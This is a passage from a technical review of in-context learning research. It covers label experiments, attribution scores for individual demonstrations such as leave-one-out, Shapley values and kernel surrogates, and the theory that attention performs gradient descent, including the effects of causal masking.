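To separate the two abilities, Pan and colleagues compared how models performed on 16 datasets with correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as digits. They reassigned the digits at random for each prompt because even "0" is somewhat associated with "negative". Performance with random labels, which measures recognition, stayed roughly the same with larger models and more demonstrations. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights was about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. Performance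 with abstract labels, which measures learning, started low and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with digits as with ordinary labels.

That same GPT-3 model could not follow flipped labels in the test by Wei and colleagues. It therefore probably failed because a flipped label's ordinary meaning works against the demonstrations, not because it was unable to use the pairs. A digit mostly has no such conflicting meaning. Consistent with this, Kossen and colleagues found that their models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones.

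However, success with abstract labels may involve very little learning. If the model can already recognise film reviews and distinguish good from bad, it only has to infer whether "0" means good or bad, and one clear demonstration is enough for that. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the prompt to a concept from training. The private messages are better evidence of learning in the fuller sense, because in that task the model also had to infer what distinguished the two writers.

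### Solving the task before choosing the label

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that the model works in two stages. An inference function first produces an internal answer that doesn't depend on the label words. A verbalization function then turns this answer into one of the labels in the demonstrations. To test this, they changed the model's internal vectors as well as its prompt. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another:

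1. They ran the model on a prompt with the labels "true" and "false". It answered "true", and they saved the last token's vector at one layer.
2. They ran it on a second prompt, which used "cat" for true and "dog" for false and had a different query. It answered "dog".
3. They repeated the second run, put the saved vector in place of the last token's vector at the same layer, and let the remaining layers finish.

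If the saved vector holds an answer that is independent of the label words, the model should output "cat", the first query's answer expressed in the second prompt's label words. The causal mask prevents the swap from changing the vectors of the second prompt's demonstrations, so the later layers can still read "cat" and "dog" from them.

In Gemma-7B, swaps in layers 1 to 17 usually had no effect, and the model still output "dog". In layers 18 to 20, the output switched to "cat", as predicted, at least 70% of the time for nearly every set of label words. In later layers, the output was increasingly "true", as though the first prompt's label was already fixed. Three other models, the largest with 70 billion weights, showed similar patterns, though the layers involved varied by model.

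Tao and colleagues ran another version to test whether the saved vector carried only the text of the first query, leaving the later layers to solve the task from scratch. They gave the two prompts different tasks but the same label words, so only the first run had worked on the task that gave the predicted answer. The swap still succeeded more often than chance in all but one setting, though less consistently. They mostly left out cases where the model's accuracy was below 70%, so the two-stage account applies to tasks the model does fairly well.

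Other work on the models' internals supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Liu decoded the intermediate vectors of a small Llama model given eight identical labels. The vectors favoured the correct answer nearly 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. The demonstrated label may have overridden a correct answer, but the score covered only queries whose answer was "dog", so a general bias towards "dog" in layers 9 to 11 would have produced the same early result. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified separate attention heads for the two abilities. The recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels, and the learning heads attended more to the query.

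A two-stage process would explain why random labels do so little harm. The first stage can rely on knowledge from training, and the second needs the list of labels, which random labeling leaves intact. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the second stage also has to learn from the input-label pairs which word stands for which answer.

### Memory or a general algorithm

Success on a familiar task may also reflect text that the model saw in training. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, avoided this problem by building prompts from random sequences of tokens, which are extremely unlikely to have appeared in the training data. In the simplest task, the prompt contains a random sequence, some unrelated tokens, and then the start of the same sequence, which the model has to continue. In the Pythia family, which was trained at many sizes, the model with 160 million weights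 was 45% to 60% accurate. Every model with at least 410 million weights was 93% to 100% accurate, which memory of particular texts can't explain.

Exact copying by a fixed rule can't fully explain them either. Such a rule should work equally well for any token, but accuracy was lower for rarer tokens at every model size. The study used each token's number in the vocabulary as a stand-in for frequency, since common tokens tend to get lower numbers. In another task, each demonstration showed four tokens followed by a copy of the token in a certain position. The largest Pythia model was 77.8% accurate when the rule was to copy the first token and 90.1% for the last, but only 22.4% for the second and 29.7% for the third. A general procedure for copying from any position would not produce this gap.

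Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorization but is not a symbolic algorithm, which would apply the same steps whatever the tokens are. That seems right for exact algorithms, but an approximate one could still produce these results, for example if the model's vectors for rare tokens were less precise and the matching failed more often for them. Among accounts that compare the model to a learning algorithm, the results therefore rule out only those that require it to treat all tokens and positions alike.

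### Asking the model for the rule

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested whether a model that predicts well can also state the rule. It used artificial rules over seven or eight attributes, each of which could be low, medium or high. A rule might require one attribute to be high and another low. Others accepted any one of several conditions, or a minimum number of them. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled cases, and the researchers checked that these cases fitted only one rule within the range they allowed, so ambiguous demonstrations could not explain any remaining failure.

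Four instruction-trained models with 24 to 72 billion weights predicted new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy. When prompted to state the rule, they gave rules that were only 50% to 63% accurate on the same cases, where guessing gives 50%. They never named exactly the right attributes. On average they listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes, which is nearly all of them.

Hints helped only in combination. For two of the three kinds of rule, models usually stated the rule correctly when given both the relevant attributes and their permitted levels. For the third kind, they also needed to be told the minimum number of conditions. But adding one wrong level to each attribute's hint reduced Mistral's success on the "any one condition" rules from 100% to 16%.

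The models may have beaten guessing without any rule, by comparing each new case with similar ones in the prompt. A model that had the exact rule and applied it reliably would have predicted every case correctly, and none came close, so the results don't establish that the models had a good rule they couldn't state. A model can also state a rule correctly without using it to predict. After a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned only to state rules, it stated 96% of them correctly, but its predictions fell to chance. When Liu and colleagues trained it on both tasks, it reached 97% and 98%.

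### Different processes with the same answers

Behavioural tests provide the strongest evidence when they rule out an explanation. Many models respond to changes in how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. A model that only recognised the task would not, so these models must do more than recognise it. A test that confirms an explanation's prediction is weaker evidence, because other explanations may predict the same response.

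Changing the labels in demonstrations can fail to distinguish a model that copies the label of the demonstration most similar to the query from one that works out a general rule. Both give flipped answers when all the labels are flipped, use "foo" and "bar" when those words replace the labels, and get worse when the labels are random. Mishra and colleagues show that this problem arises in practice. For each text, they took the most similar examples and chose the most common label among them, without using a language model. On two of their three datasets, this achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from having those examples in its prompt. They say their tests identify which mapping the answers match but not the internal cause.

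Testing a model on a query unlike any of the demonstrations might show whether it copies labels from similar demonstrations or has learned a rule. It would not show whether the model learned a flipped rule from scratch or recognised film reviews and applied a general "say the opposite" operation from its training. Each new test can distinguish between some processes, but there will always be others that give the same outputs on every test tried so far.

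Changing the model's internal vectors narrows the range of possible processes further, but still leaves more than one. Tao and colleagues can say roughly where in the network an answer becomes available, but not how the model reached it. When the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it may be reasoning about meaning or relying on a shortcut, such as how many words the two sentences share.

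## How is the effect of a single demonstration measured?

To measure how much one demonstration contributed to an answer, researchers usually remove it from the prompt and run the model again.

Let N be the set of n demonstrations in a prompt. For any subset S, let v(S) be the probability that the model assigns to the answer when the prompt contains only the demonstrations in S, in their original order, followed by the query. If the answer has several tokens, v(S) is the probability of the whole answer. Some studies instead use the log probability, the loss (which is lower when the model does better) or the accuracy over many queries. The usual scores for a demonstration's effect are all computed from v, but they use different subsets and weight them differently.

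### Three scores and their costs

The leave-one-out effect compares the full prompt with the prompt that lacks demonstration i:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

A positive score means that the demonstration made the answer more likely.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the demonstrations join the prompt one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of i is the average rise in v when i joins:

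φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The formula therefore averages within each size first, then across sizes. The values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total effect of having demonstrations at all. An exact calculation requires v for every subset. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prompt Valuation based on Shapley Values* that the general problem is #P-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known, and they estimate the values from random samples.

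A surrogate model is a simple function that predicts v from a list of which demonstrations are present. Let sᵢ be 1 if demonstration i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The linear version is

g(s) = α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ

The experimenter runs the model on m random subsets, picks the α and β that minimize the average squared error, and uses βᵢ as the score of demonstration i.

| Score | Model calls for n demonstrations | Calls for n = 8 |
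|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 9 |
| Shapley, exact | 2ⁿ | 256 |
| Shapley, from r random orders | up to rn + 1 | up to 161 for r = 20 |
| Linear surrogate | m, which the experimenter chooses | at least 9 for ordinary regression |

Fitting a surrogate takes fewer calls if most of its coefficients are close to zero. *ContextCite* (2024) needed only 32 random subsets to score 98 sentences of a document. It used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the size of coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. LASSO suits questions about a document because the answer often depends on a few sentences. It is less clearly suited to demonstrations, because many similar ones may each contribute a little.

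*ContextCite* and its successors also fit the surrogate to the logit of the probability, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of to p. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that logits, like the output of a linear function, can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

### Two duplicates and a bystander

Suppose a prompt has three demonstrations. A and B are duplicates, and C is uninformative. The correct answer has a probability of 0.2 with neither A nor B, and 0.8 with either or both.

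If we remove only A, the probability stays at 0.8 because B is still there. It also stays at 0.8 if we remove only B or only C, so all three leave-one-out scores are 0. But removing A and B together lowers the probability by 0.6.

A's Shapley value is 0.3, because adding A raises the probability by 0.6 in the half of the orders where it comes before B and by nothing in the other half. B's value is also 0.3. C never changes the probability, so its value is 0.

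A linear surrogate fitted to all eight subsets gives the same scores. The probability averages 0.8 over the four subsets with A and 0.5 over the four without it, so A's coefficient is 0.3. B's is also 0.3, C's is 0, and α is 0.35. But the surrogate's predictions are wrong for every subset:

| Duplicates present | Actual probability | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.35 |
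| One | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.95 |

For the full prompt, the additive model predicts 0.95 because it adds B's 0.3 whether or not A is present. Fitting it to logits lowers the prediction to 0.89, which is closer, but the remaining error has the same cause.

A leave-one-out score of zero can therefore mean that a demonstration had no effect, like C, or that another one would have had the same effect, like A. Shapley values distinguish these two cases, but they don't show whether two demonstrations are substitutes or work only together. If the probability were 0.8 only when both A and B are present, and 0.2 otherwise, the Shapley values and the surrogate's coefficients would still be 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The leave-one-out scores would change to 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and the surrogate would predict 0.65 for the full prompt, which is too low instead of too high. So it's worth computing leave-one-out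 scores alongside Shapley values, and checking a surrogate's prediction for the full prompt before relying on its coefficients.

The Shapley values and the surrogate's coefficients can differ. With three duplicates instead of two, each has a Shapley value of 0.2 but a coefficient of 0.15, because the regression weights all subsets equally while the Shapley formula weights all subset sizes equally. Neither number is the true effect, and a reader should choose a measure by its purpose, using the leave-one-out score to check whether a line is safe to delete and something like the Shapley value to divide the credit.

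### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

Nine model calls are practical, but a prompt with hundreds of demonstrations needs hundreds of calls for each answer. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts, such as scoring with a small model from the same family and removing whole groups of text before single pieces. Together these made the calculation 300 or more times faster in the best case. The group shortcut assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. In the paper's question-answering data, the two had a correlation of 0.97. In the example above, though, the leave-one-out scores of A and B sum to 0, while removing both together causes a drop of 0.6. The shortcut probably works poorly for prompts with many similar demonstrations.

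In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) developed a method whose number of model calls depends on the error ε that the user will accept, not on the length of the prompt. The number of calls grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, and they proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The method gives each piece of text a weight that fades it out gradually, and uses derivatives with respect to those weights to estimate the effect of removing text completely. The guarantee requires "stability", which roughly means that the higher-order terms, including those for interactions between pieces, shrink quickly. Their test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 12 passages was consistent with stability, but they say that removing passages directly may be faster at this size.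 Direct removal may also be faster for most prompts with demonstrations, which rarely have more than a few dozen.

### Scoring a pool of candidates

Leave-one-out scores explain one answer to one query. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, wanted to know which demonstrations in a large pool tend to help. For each task they had 400 candidates and 200 validation queries. They built random prompts of k demonstrations, with k as large as the model's context window allowed, and measured each prompt's accuracy. The in-context influence of a candidate is

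I(i) = average accuracy of prompts with i − average accuracy of prompts without i

Each candidate demonstration appeared in at least 30 prompts on average. With 50 demonstrations per prompt, this required 240 prompts, or 48,000 prompt-query pairs. That is a lot of computation for explaining one answer, but little compared with retraining a model hundreds of times, which the equivalent scores for training data require.

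Across nine tasks and seven models, choosing the candidates with the highest influence worked better than choosing at random, by similarity or by several other rules. Linear surrogates fitted to the same prompts did about equally well. The headline result, a gap of 16.3 percentage points between prompts drawn from the most and least influential fifths of the pool, was the largest of 36 reported gaps. It came from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on science questions. Six of the gaps were negative.

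Every prompt in this method has the same number of demonstrations, so a prompt without i has another demonstration in its place. The score therefore measures i relative to the demonstrations that replace it. In the duplicates example with one demonstration per prompt, C gets an influence of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, even though it does no harm, because it takes a slot that A or B could have filled. With two per prompt, all three get zero, because every pair contains A or B.

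Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DemoShapley*, let the number of demonstrations vary:

1. They draw some candidates at random and put them in a random order.
2. They measure the model's accuracy with only the task instructions.
3. They add the demonstrations one at a time and record how much the accuracy changes at each step.
4. They repeat this with new draws and average the changes for each candidate.

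A variant, Beta-DemoShapley, gives more weight to changes in short prompts, where a single demonstration tends to matter more. The published algorithm departs from the Shapley formula by updating a candidate's average only when the change exceeds a threshold, skipping smaller changes instead of counting them as zeros. In the example, A and B would each get 0.6 instead of 0.3, because the algorithm would ignore every order in which that demonstration joined second. Scores computed this way no longer add up to the total effect.

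To test the method, Xie and colleagues flipped the labels of 10 demonstrations in a pool of 100 and counted how many of those 10 were among the 20 lowest-scoring, where a random ranking would put two on average.

| Method | Toxic text, ChatGPT-3.5 | Toxic text, GPT-J | Income, ChatGPT-3.5 | Income, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| In-context influence | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
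| Leave-one-out | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Of the 40 flipped labels, leave-one-out found 16, in-context influence found 22, and DemoShapley found 25. The difference between the last two is too small to mean much, but both averaging methods found more than leave-one-out, as one would expect if other demonstrations often make up for the one removed.

These studies mostly judge a score by whether it helps to pick good demonstrations, which is fairly weak evidence that the score explains anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, picked good sets without scoring individual demonstrations. They trained small classifiers to predict whether a whole set would lead to the right answer for a given query. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised average accuracy on five tasks from 73.3% with a random set to 77.6%.

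### Kernel surrogates

A linear surrogate can't represent the overlap between two duplicate demonstrations, A and B, because it gives A the same coefficient whether or not B is present. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) worked out what the coefficients measure in such cases and proposed a surrogate that allows for interactions. They developed it to score the tasks that a model trains on, then applied it to demonstrations.

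Their analysis starts from the full set, where every sᵢ is 1, and approximates the performance F near that point:

F(s) ≈ F(full) + Σᵢ gᵢ(sᵢ − 1) + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ(sᵢ − 1)(sⱼ − 1)

Here gᵢ is the rate at which F changes with the weight on item i, and Hᵢⱼ is the interaction between i and j. Suppose the experimenter includes each item independently with probability p. The best linear coefficient for i is then the covariance of sᵢ and F divided by the variance of sᵢ. Substituting the approximation for F gives

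βᵢ ≈ gᵢ − (1 − p) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ + ½(1 − 2p) Hᵢᵢ

Influence functions estimate the first term, gᵢ, which is how a prediction would change if one training example got slightly more weight. So linear surrogates and influence functions agree when the interactions are close to zero. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with an ordinary classifier trained on 455 medical cases, where both scores had correlations of at least 0.97 with the effect of retraining without each case. Their subsets contained 430 of the 455 cases, so 1 − p was only about 0.05 and even sizeable interactions would have had little effect on the coefficients.

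The duplicates show what happens when interactions are large. One way to extend the example to weights a and b between 0 and 1 is v = 0.2 + 0.6(a + b − ab). At the full prompt, the slope for A is 0.6(1 − b) = 0, and the interaction between A and B is −0.6. The formula then gives A a surrogate coefficient of 0.6(1 − p), which comes entirely from the interaction. This coefficient is 0.3 if the sampled prompts keep half of the demonstrations and 0.06 if they keep 90%. The influence function, like leave-one-out, gives A zero.

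Giving a training example slightly more weight means counting its error a little more. Liaw and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what slightly more weight means for a demonstration in a prompt, and the formula with ab is only one way to fill in the values between absent and present.

The kernel surrogate predicts the result for a new subset from the results for similar ones. It measures similarity by

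k(s, s′) = exp(−γd)

where d is the number of demonstrations that are in one subset but not the other, and γ sets how quickly the similarity falls. The prediction is a weighted sum over the m measured subsets:

g(s) = Σᵢ θᵢ k(s⁽ⁱ⁾, s), with θ = (K + λI)⁻¹F

K is the table of similarities between the measured subsets, F is the list of their results, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps the surrogate from fitting noise. With all eight subsets measured and λ = 0, the surrogate reproduces the duplicates example exactly, including the 0.8 for the full prompt, because it was fitted to all eight results. In practice, its usefulness depends on how well it predicts the results of unmeasured subsets.

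The kernel surrogate has no coefficients for individual demonstrations, so Zhang and colleagues score each demonstration by averaging the surrogate's predictions over sampled subsets that contain it. In the example, this gives 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.65 for C, the same ranking as the linear coefficients. The individual scores don't reflect the overlap between A and B, although the surrogate represents it correctly.

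### Estimating the results without running the model

Zhang and colleagues also avoid running the model on every subset. They run it on one anchor prompt S₀ and compute the gradient of the output f with respect to the prompt's embedding φ, its representation as numbers. For any other set S, they estimate

f(S) ≈ f(S₀) + ∇f(S₀) · (φ(S) − φ(S₀))

After the first run, estimating the output for each new subset takes only arithmetic. On average, the estimate was off by about 0.5% of the output. Even an error this small could matter, because the change that a single demonstration causes may also be a small fraction of the output.

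The estimate also seems to work against the purpose of the kernel. If the embedding consists of the tokens' starting vectors, the formula adds up a separate contribution from each token. Apart from changes in position, demonstrations could then interact only in the last step, which converts the outputs into a loss.

The in-context tests used Qwen3-8B and two tasks. One was judging film reviews. In the other, a text says that a coin is heads up and that each of two people flips it or doesn't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. For each task there were 50 candidate demonstrations and 200 random sets of four, 80 of which served to fit the surrogate. The measure was the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation:

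| Method | Film reviews | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Kernel surrogate | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The kernel surrogate performed best on both tasks, though it left much of the ordering unexplained. Prompts made from its four top-scoring demonstrations also had lower loss than prompts made from the linear surrogate's top four, but the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

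Interactions probably don't account for most of the improvement. Fifty demonstrations form 1,225 pairs, and 80 sets of four can contain at most 480 of them, so most pairs never appeared in the same set. Zhang and colleagues also varied γ, apparently on the coin-flip task. At γ = 0.00001, exp(−γd) is almost exactly 1 − γd, which makes the surrogate effectively linear, yet its rank correlation was still 0.51. A separate comparison of prediction errors favors the full kernel more clearly. The error was 0.8 for the linear surrogate, 0.6 for a linear kernel and 0.4 for the full kernel. Since a linear kernel can't represent interactions either, the drop from 0.8 to 0.6 probably comes from the penalty λ, while the drop from 0.6 to 0.4 may reflect real interactions.

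The coin-flip examples also show that a high score reveals little about how the model reaches its answer. In all three examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the most helpful demonstration has the same sequence of flips and the same answer as the query, while the most harmful one has the opposite answer. A model could produce this pattern either by tracking the coin or by copying the answer from the most similar demonstration.

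All of these surrogates take only the set of demonstrations as input and ignore their order. Zhang and colleagues justify this by reporting that reordering the same demonstrations changed the loss by about 11% of its mean, which they consider minor. They suggest adding the order as an input for tasks where it matters more.

### What deletion changes under a causal mask

Under a causal mask, deleting a demonstration does not change the vectors of earlier demonstrations, but the model recomputes the vectors of later ones. The text after the deleted demonstration also moves to earlier positions.

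Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *KVEraser*, which tries to erase passages from a model's key-value cache. Removing only a passage's own entries stops the passage from affecting the answer directly, but it can still do so through later text whose vectors it has already changed. In their tests, this method could fail completely.

An experimenter can therefore "remove" a demonstration in at least three ways:

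| What the experimenter does | Direct route | Route through later demonstrations | Positions of later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the text and reruns the model | closed | closed | shift |
| Hides it from all later tokens | closed | closed | stay the same |
| Hides it from the query and answer only | closed | open | stay the same |

Liaw and colleagues use the second way, and show that it gives exactly the same result as deleting the text while holding all other positions fixed. Comparing the first two rows shows roughly how much the shift matters, and comparing the last two shows roughly how much the indirect route matters. The parts may not add up exactly to the total effect, since the two routes can interact.

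An ordinary leave-one-out score mixes all of these effects, in proportions that depend on the demonstration's position. The last demonstration has no successors, so its score reflects its direct effect and the shift in the query's position when it is removed. The first demonstration's score also includes its effect on every other demonstration, so the first may score higher than the last even if its content is no more useful.

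The mask does reduce the computation. Everything before the deleted demonstration stays valid in the cache, so with eight demonstrations the model reprocesses 28 demonstrations across all eight deletions instead of 56. Liu and colleagues report this saving of about half for caching in *AttriBoT*.

Order also affects the leave-one-out scores of identical demonstrations. If A and B are identical and adjacent, deleting either leaves the same text, so their scores must be equal even if the model attends to only one of them. If a different demonstration C is between them, deleting A leaves C followed by B, and deleting B leaves A followed by C. A causal model may give the answer a different probability in each case, so A and B may get different scores.

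Shapley values depend on how the demonstrations are added to the prompt. If each one is inserted at its original position, its contribution includes its effect on the demonstrations after it. Xie and colleagues instead add each new demonstration at the end, just before the query, where it can't change the vectors of any earlier one. If "France → Paris" helps the model make better use of "Japan → Tokyo", the gain appears only when "Japan → Tokyo" is added, so it counts toward the value of "Japan → Tokyo".

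## Do the demonstrations act as training data for gradient descent?

Removal scores measure how the answer changes when a demonstration is removed, but they don't explain how the model uses its demonstrations. The best-developed theory is that the forward pass, a single run of the network from prompt to prediction, trains a small model on the demonstrations by gradient descent and applies it to the query. If so, a demonstration would influence an answer the way a training example influences an ordinary trained model, as some attribution methods assume.

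Gradient descent is the standard way to train a model. It works out how the error would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest regression, one weight w predicts w·x for an input x. With n examples, the loss is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of size η replaces w by a new weight:

w ← w + (η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

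Each example contributes its error, yᵢ − w·xᵢ, multiplied by its input, to the weight update. Suppose two examples have the same input, x = 1, but different outputs, y = 1 and y = 3. No weight fits both, and the loss is lowest at w = 2. Starting from 0 with η = ½, gradient descent goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving the distance to 2 each time.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can do this arithmetic. They dropped the softmax, which leaves linear self-attention, where the plain dot product of a query vector and a key serves as the attention weight. They also put each demonstration into a single token holding the pair (x, y), and gave the query the token (x_query, 0). With a starting weight of zero, the construction is:

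1. The key and query vectors keep only the x part, so the attention weight between tokens i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ.
2. The value keeps only the second entry of the token, with its sign reversed.
3. The layer multiplies the sum of the weighted values by η/n and adds it to the token.

If r stands for the second entry, the layer computes

rⱼ ← rⱼ − (η/n) Σᵢ rᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

At the start, rᵢ is yᵢ, and (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is the weight w that gradient descent reaches after one step from zero. So each demonstration's second entry becomes yⱼ − w·xⱼ, its error under the new weight. The query's entry becomes −w·x_query, which is the prediction with its sign reversed. In the two-example case with η = ½ and a query of x = 2, the demonstrations then hold errors of 0 and 2 and the query token holds −2, so the prediction is 2. The weight w = 1 is reflected only in these values and isn't itself stored in any token.

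Because the tokens now hold errors instead of labels, a second layer of the same kind takes a second step. Ding and colleagues proved this for any number of layers, if all the demonstrations attend to one another and nothing attends to the query, which has no real label. With enough layers and a suitable step size, the prediction approaches that of the least-squares solution, the weight that minimizes the loss.

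A construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained such models. Each training prompt contained ten examples of a new random regression task. The trained one-layer model made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling. Both also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear self-attention can't do better than one such step on this kind of task. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives an intuitive reason why gradient descent keeps appearing in these models. Attention multiplies inputs together, which is what a gradient step requires. The exact solution, Σxy/Σx² for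 a single weight, also requires a division, which repeated gradient steps carry out implicitly.

The match with gradient descent was looser for more realistic models. Models with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with a modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs at each step. For a five-layer model, this required tuning ten extra numbers, which makes a close fit weaker evidence. The fit was also worse with softmax attention.

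Real prompts also put x and y in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on such prompts, the first layer appeared to merge each pair and the second to take one gradient step. But the first layer moved information from each output token back to the input token before it, which a causal mask forbids. A causal model would have to move information from the input token to the output token instead.

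### What the causal mask does to the derivation

Under a causal mask, the sum for token j covers only the tokens up to j, so no single weight describes all the tokens. Ding and colleagues therefore give each position its own weight wⱼ, which starts at zero and changes at every layer:

wⱼ ← wⱼ + (η/n) Σ (yᵢ − wᵢ·xᵢ) xᵢ, summed over i ≤ j

This differs from ordinary gradient descent because the error for demonstration i depends on wᵢ, the weight at that demonstration's position. The query's prediction uses wₙ, the weight at the last demonstration.

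In the two-example case with y = 1 first, position 1 has access only to that example, so w₁ settles at 1 and the first error vanishes. From then on, only the second error moves w₂, which stops changing when 3 − w₂ = 0. The query therefore gets a weight of 3. If the order is reversed, it gets a weight of 1. With full attention, it gets 2 in either order. Applying the update layer by layer with η = ½ gives:

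| Layers | Full attention | Causal, y = 1 then 3 | Causal, y = 3 then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.16 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 2.68 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.02 | 1.51 |
| No limit | 2 | 3 | 1 |

After one layer, the mask makes no difference because the query attends to every demonstration and the demonstrations still hold their original labels. From the second layer on, the query attends to errors computed from different parts of the prompt. In the last column, the weight rises almost to 2 before falling back to 1, so the weights in a model with few layers can be far from the values they would settle at.

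The same reasoning works for any number of demonstrations. Once the weights have settled, each demonstration has zero error under its own weight. Moving from position j to j + 1 adds one term to the sum, a multiple of xⱼ₊₁, and that multiple has to be just large enough to fit the new example:

wⱼ₊₁ = wⱼ + (yⱼ₊₁ − wⱼ·xⱼ₊₁) xⱼ₊₁ / ‖xⱼ₊₁‖²

This is online gradient descent, which goes through the examples once and updates the weight after each. Its step size is 1/‖x‖², which doesn't shrink as the examples accumulate. Every step removes the newest example's error completely, even if that makes earlier examples fit worse. A shrinking step would average the examples. With a full step for the first example and a half step for the second, the weight would end at 2 in either order, since 1 + ½(3 − 1) = 2 and 3 + ½(1 − 3) = 2. Because the step doesn't shrink, adding demonstrations does not guarantee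 that the weight approaches the best one.

Ding and colleagues prove this result for only one particular choice of weights. Training a causal model might produce weights that work better, so their title, *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning*, is broader than the proof supports.

### Prefix and causal attention in experiments

Ding and colleagues first ran the constructed weights on regression tasks with 40 demonstrations, each with 16 input numbers. With prefix attention, the error on new queries kept falling as they added layers, but with causal attention it stayed above 0.1. Even with unlimited layers, the causal version needed more than 100 demonstrations to get the error below 0.01. The labels in these tasks fit a single rule exactly, so the corrections shrink by themselves as the weight improves. Noisy labels would presumably be harder for the causal version.

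They then trained ordinary softmax transformers with 24 layers, using each mask:

| Task | Prefix | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, squared error | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| Nonlinear regression, squared error | 0.00009 | 0.0029 |
| Three-way classification, share wrong | 27.6% | 32.1% |

The prefix models did better on all three tasks. But the trained causal model's error on linear regression was 0.016, far below the 0.1 at which the constructed weights stopped improving on the same kind of problem, so the trained model must use a better method than the one in the proof. Shuffling the demonstrations during training also lowered the causal model's classification error to 26.2%, compared with 26.1% for the prefix model, though the gap in regression remained.

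For language models, Ding and colleagues trained decoder-only versions of Google's T5 from scratch, once with each mask, then trained them to follow instructions. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing gives 25% accuracy, with five demonstrations in each prompt. They also tested them on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, with three demonstrations in each prompt.

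| Model size | MMLU, prefix | MMLU, causal | BBH, prefix | BBH, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 24.8 |
| Large | 32.0 | 26.9 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| XL | 39.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 32.0 |

The nine-point gap for the XL model on MMLU is large, but it may have little to do with gradient descent. The T5 models learned by filling in missing stretches of text, while most causal models learn by predicting the next token, so the causal versions may have been at a disadvantage. If the prefix included the question, the benefit could also come from reading the question in both directions. With PaLM 2, a stronger family of models, the gap on MMLU was 3.3 to 3.8 points. Google had pretrained those models on a mixture of objectives before Ding and colleagues fine-tuned them with one mask or the other. They say they do not claim that prefix attention would help a model pretrained only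 with a causal mask.

One of their experiments comes closer to isolating attention between demonstrations. They fine-tuned PaLI-X, a model that handles images and text, to caption images from a few examples, using three attention masks in the part of the model that reads the examples. The intermediate mask let tokens attend freely within an example but only backwards between examples. With four examples, the caption scores were 106.7 for full attention, 104.8 for the intermediate mask and 102.3 for the causal mask. Attention from earlier examples to later ones therefore accounted for 1.9 points of the 4.4-point gap between full and causal attention, and attention to later tokens within each example accounted for the other 2.5. With eight examples, the contributions were 1.5 and 1.1 points. The derivation treats each demonstration as a single token, so it concerns only attention between demonstrations.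 The total gap between prefix and causal models thus probably overstates the effect that the derivation predicts.

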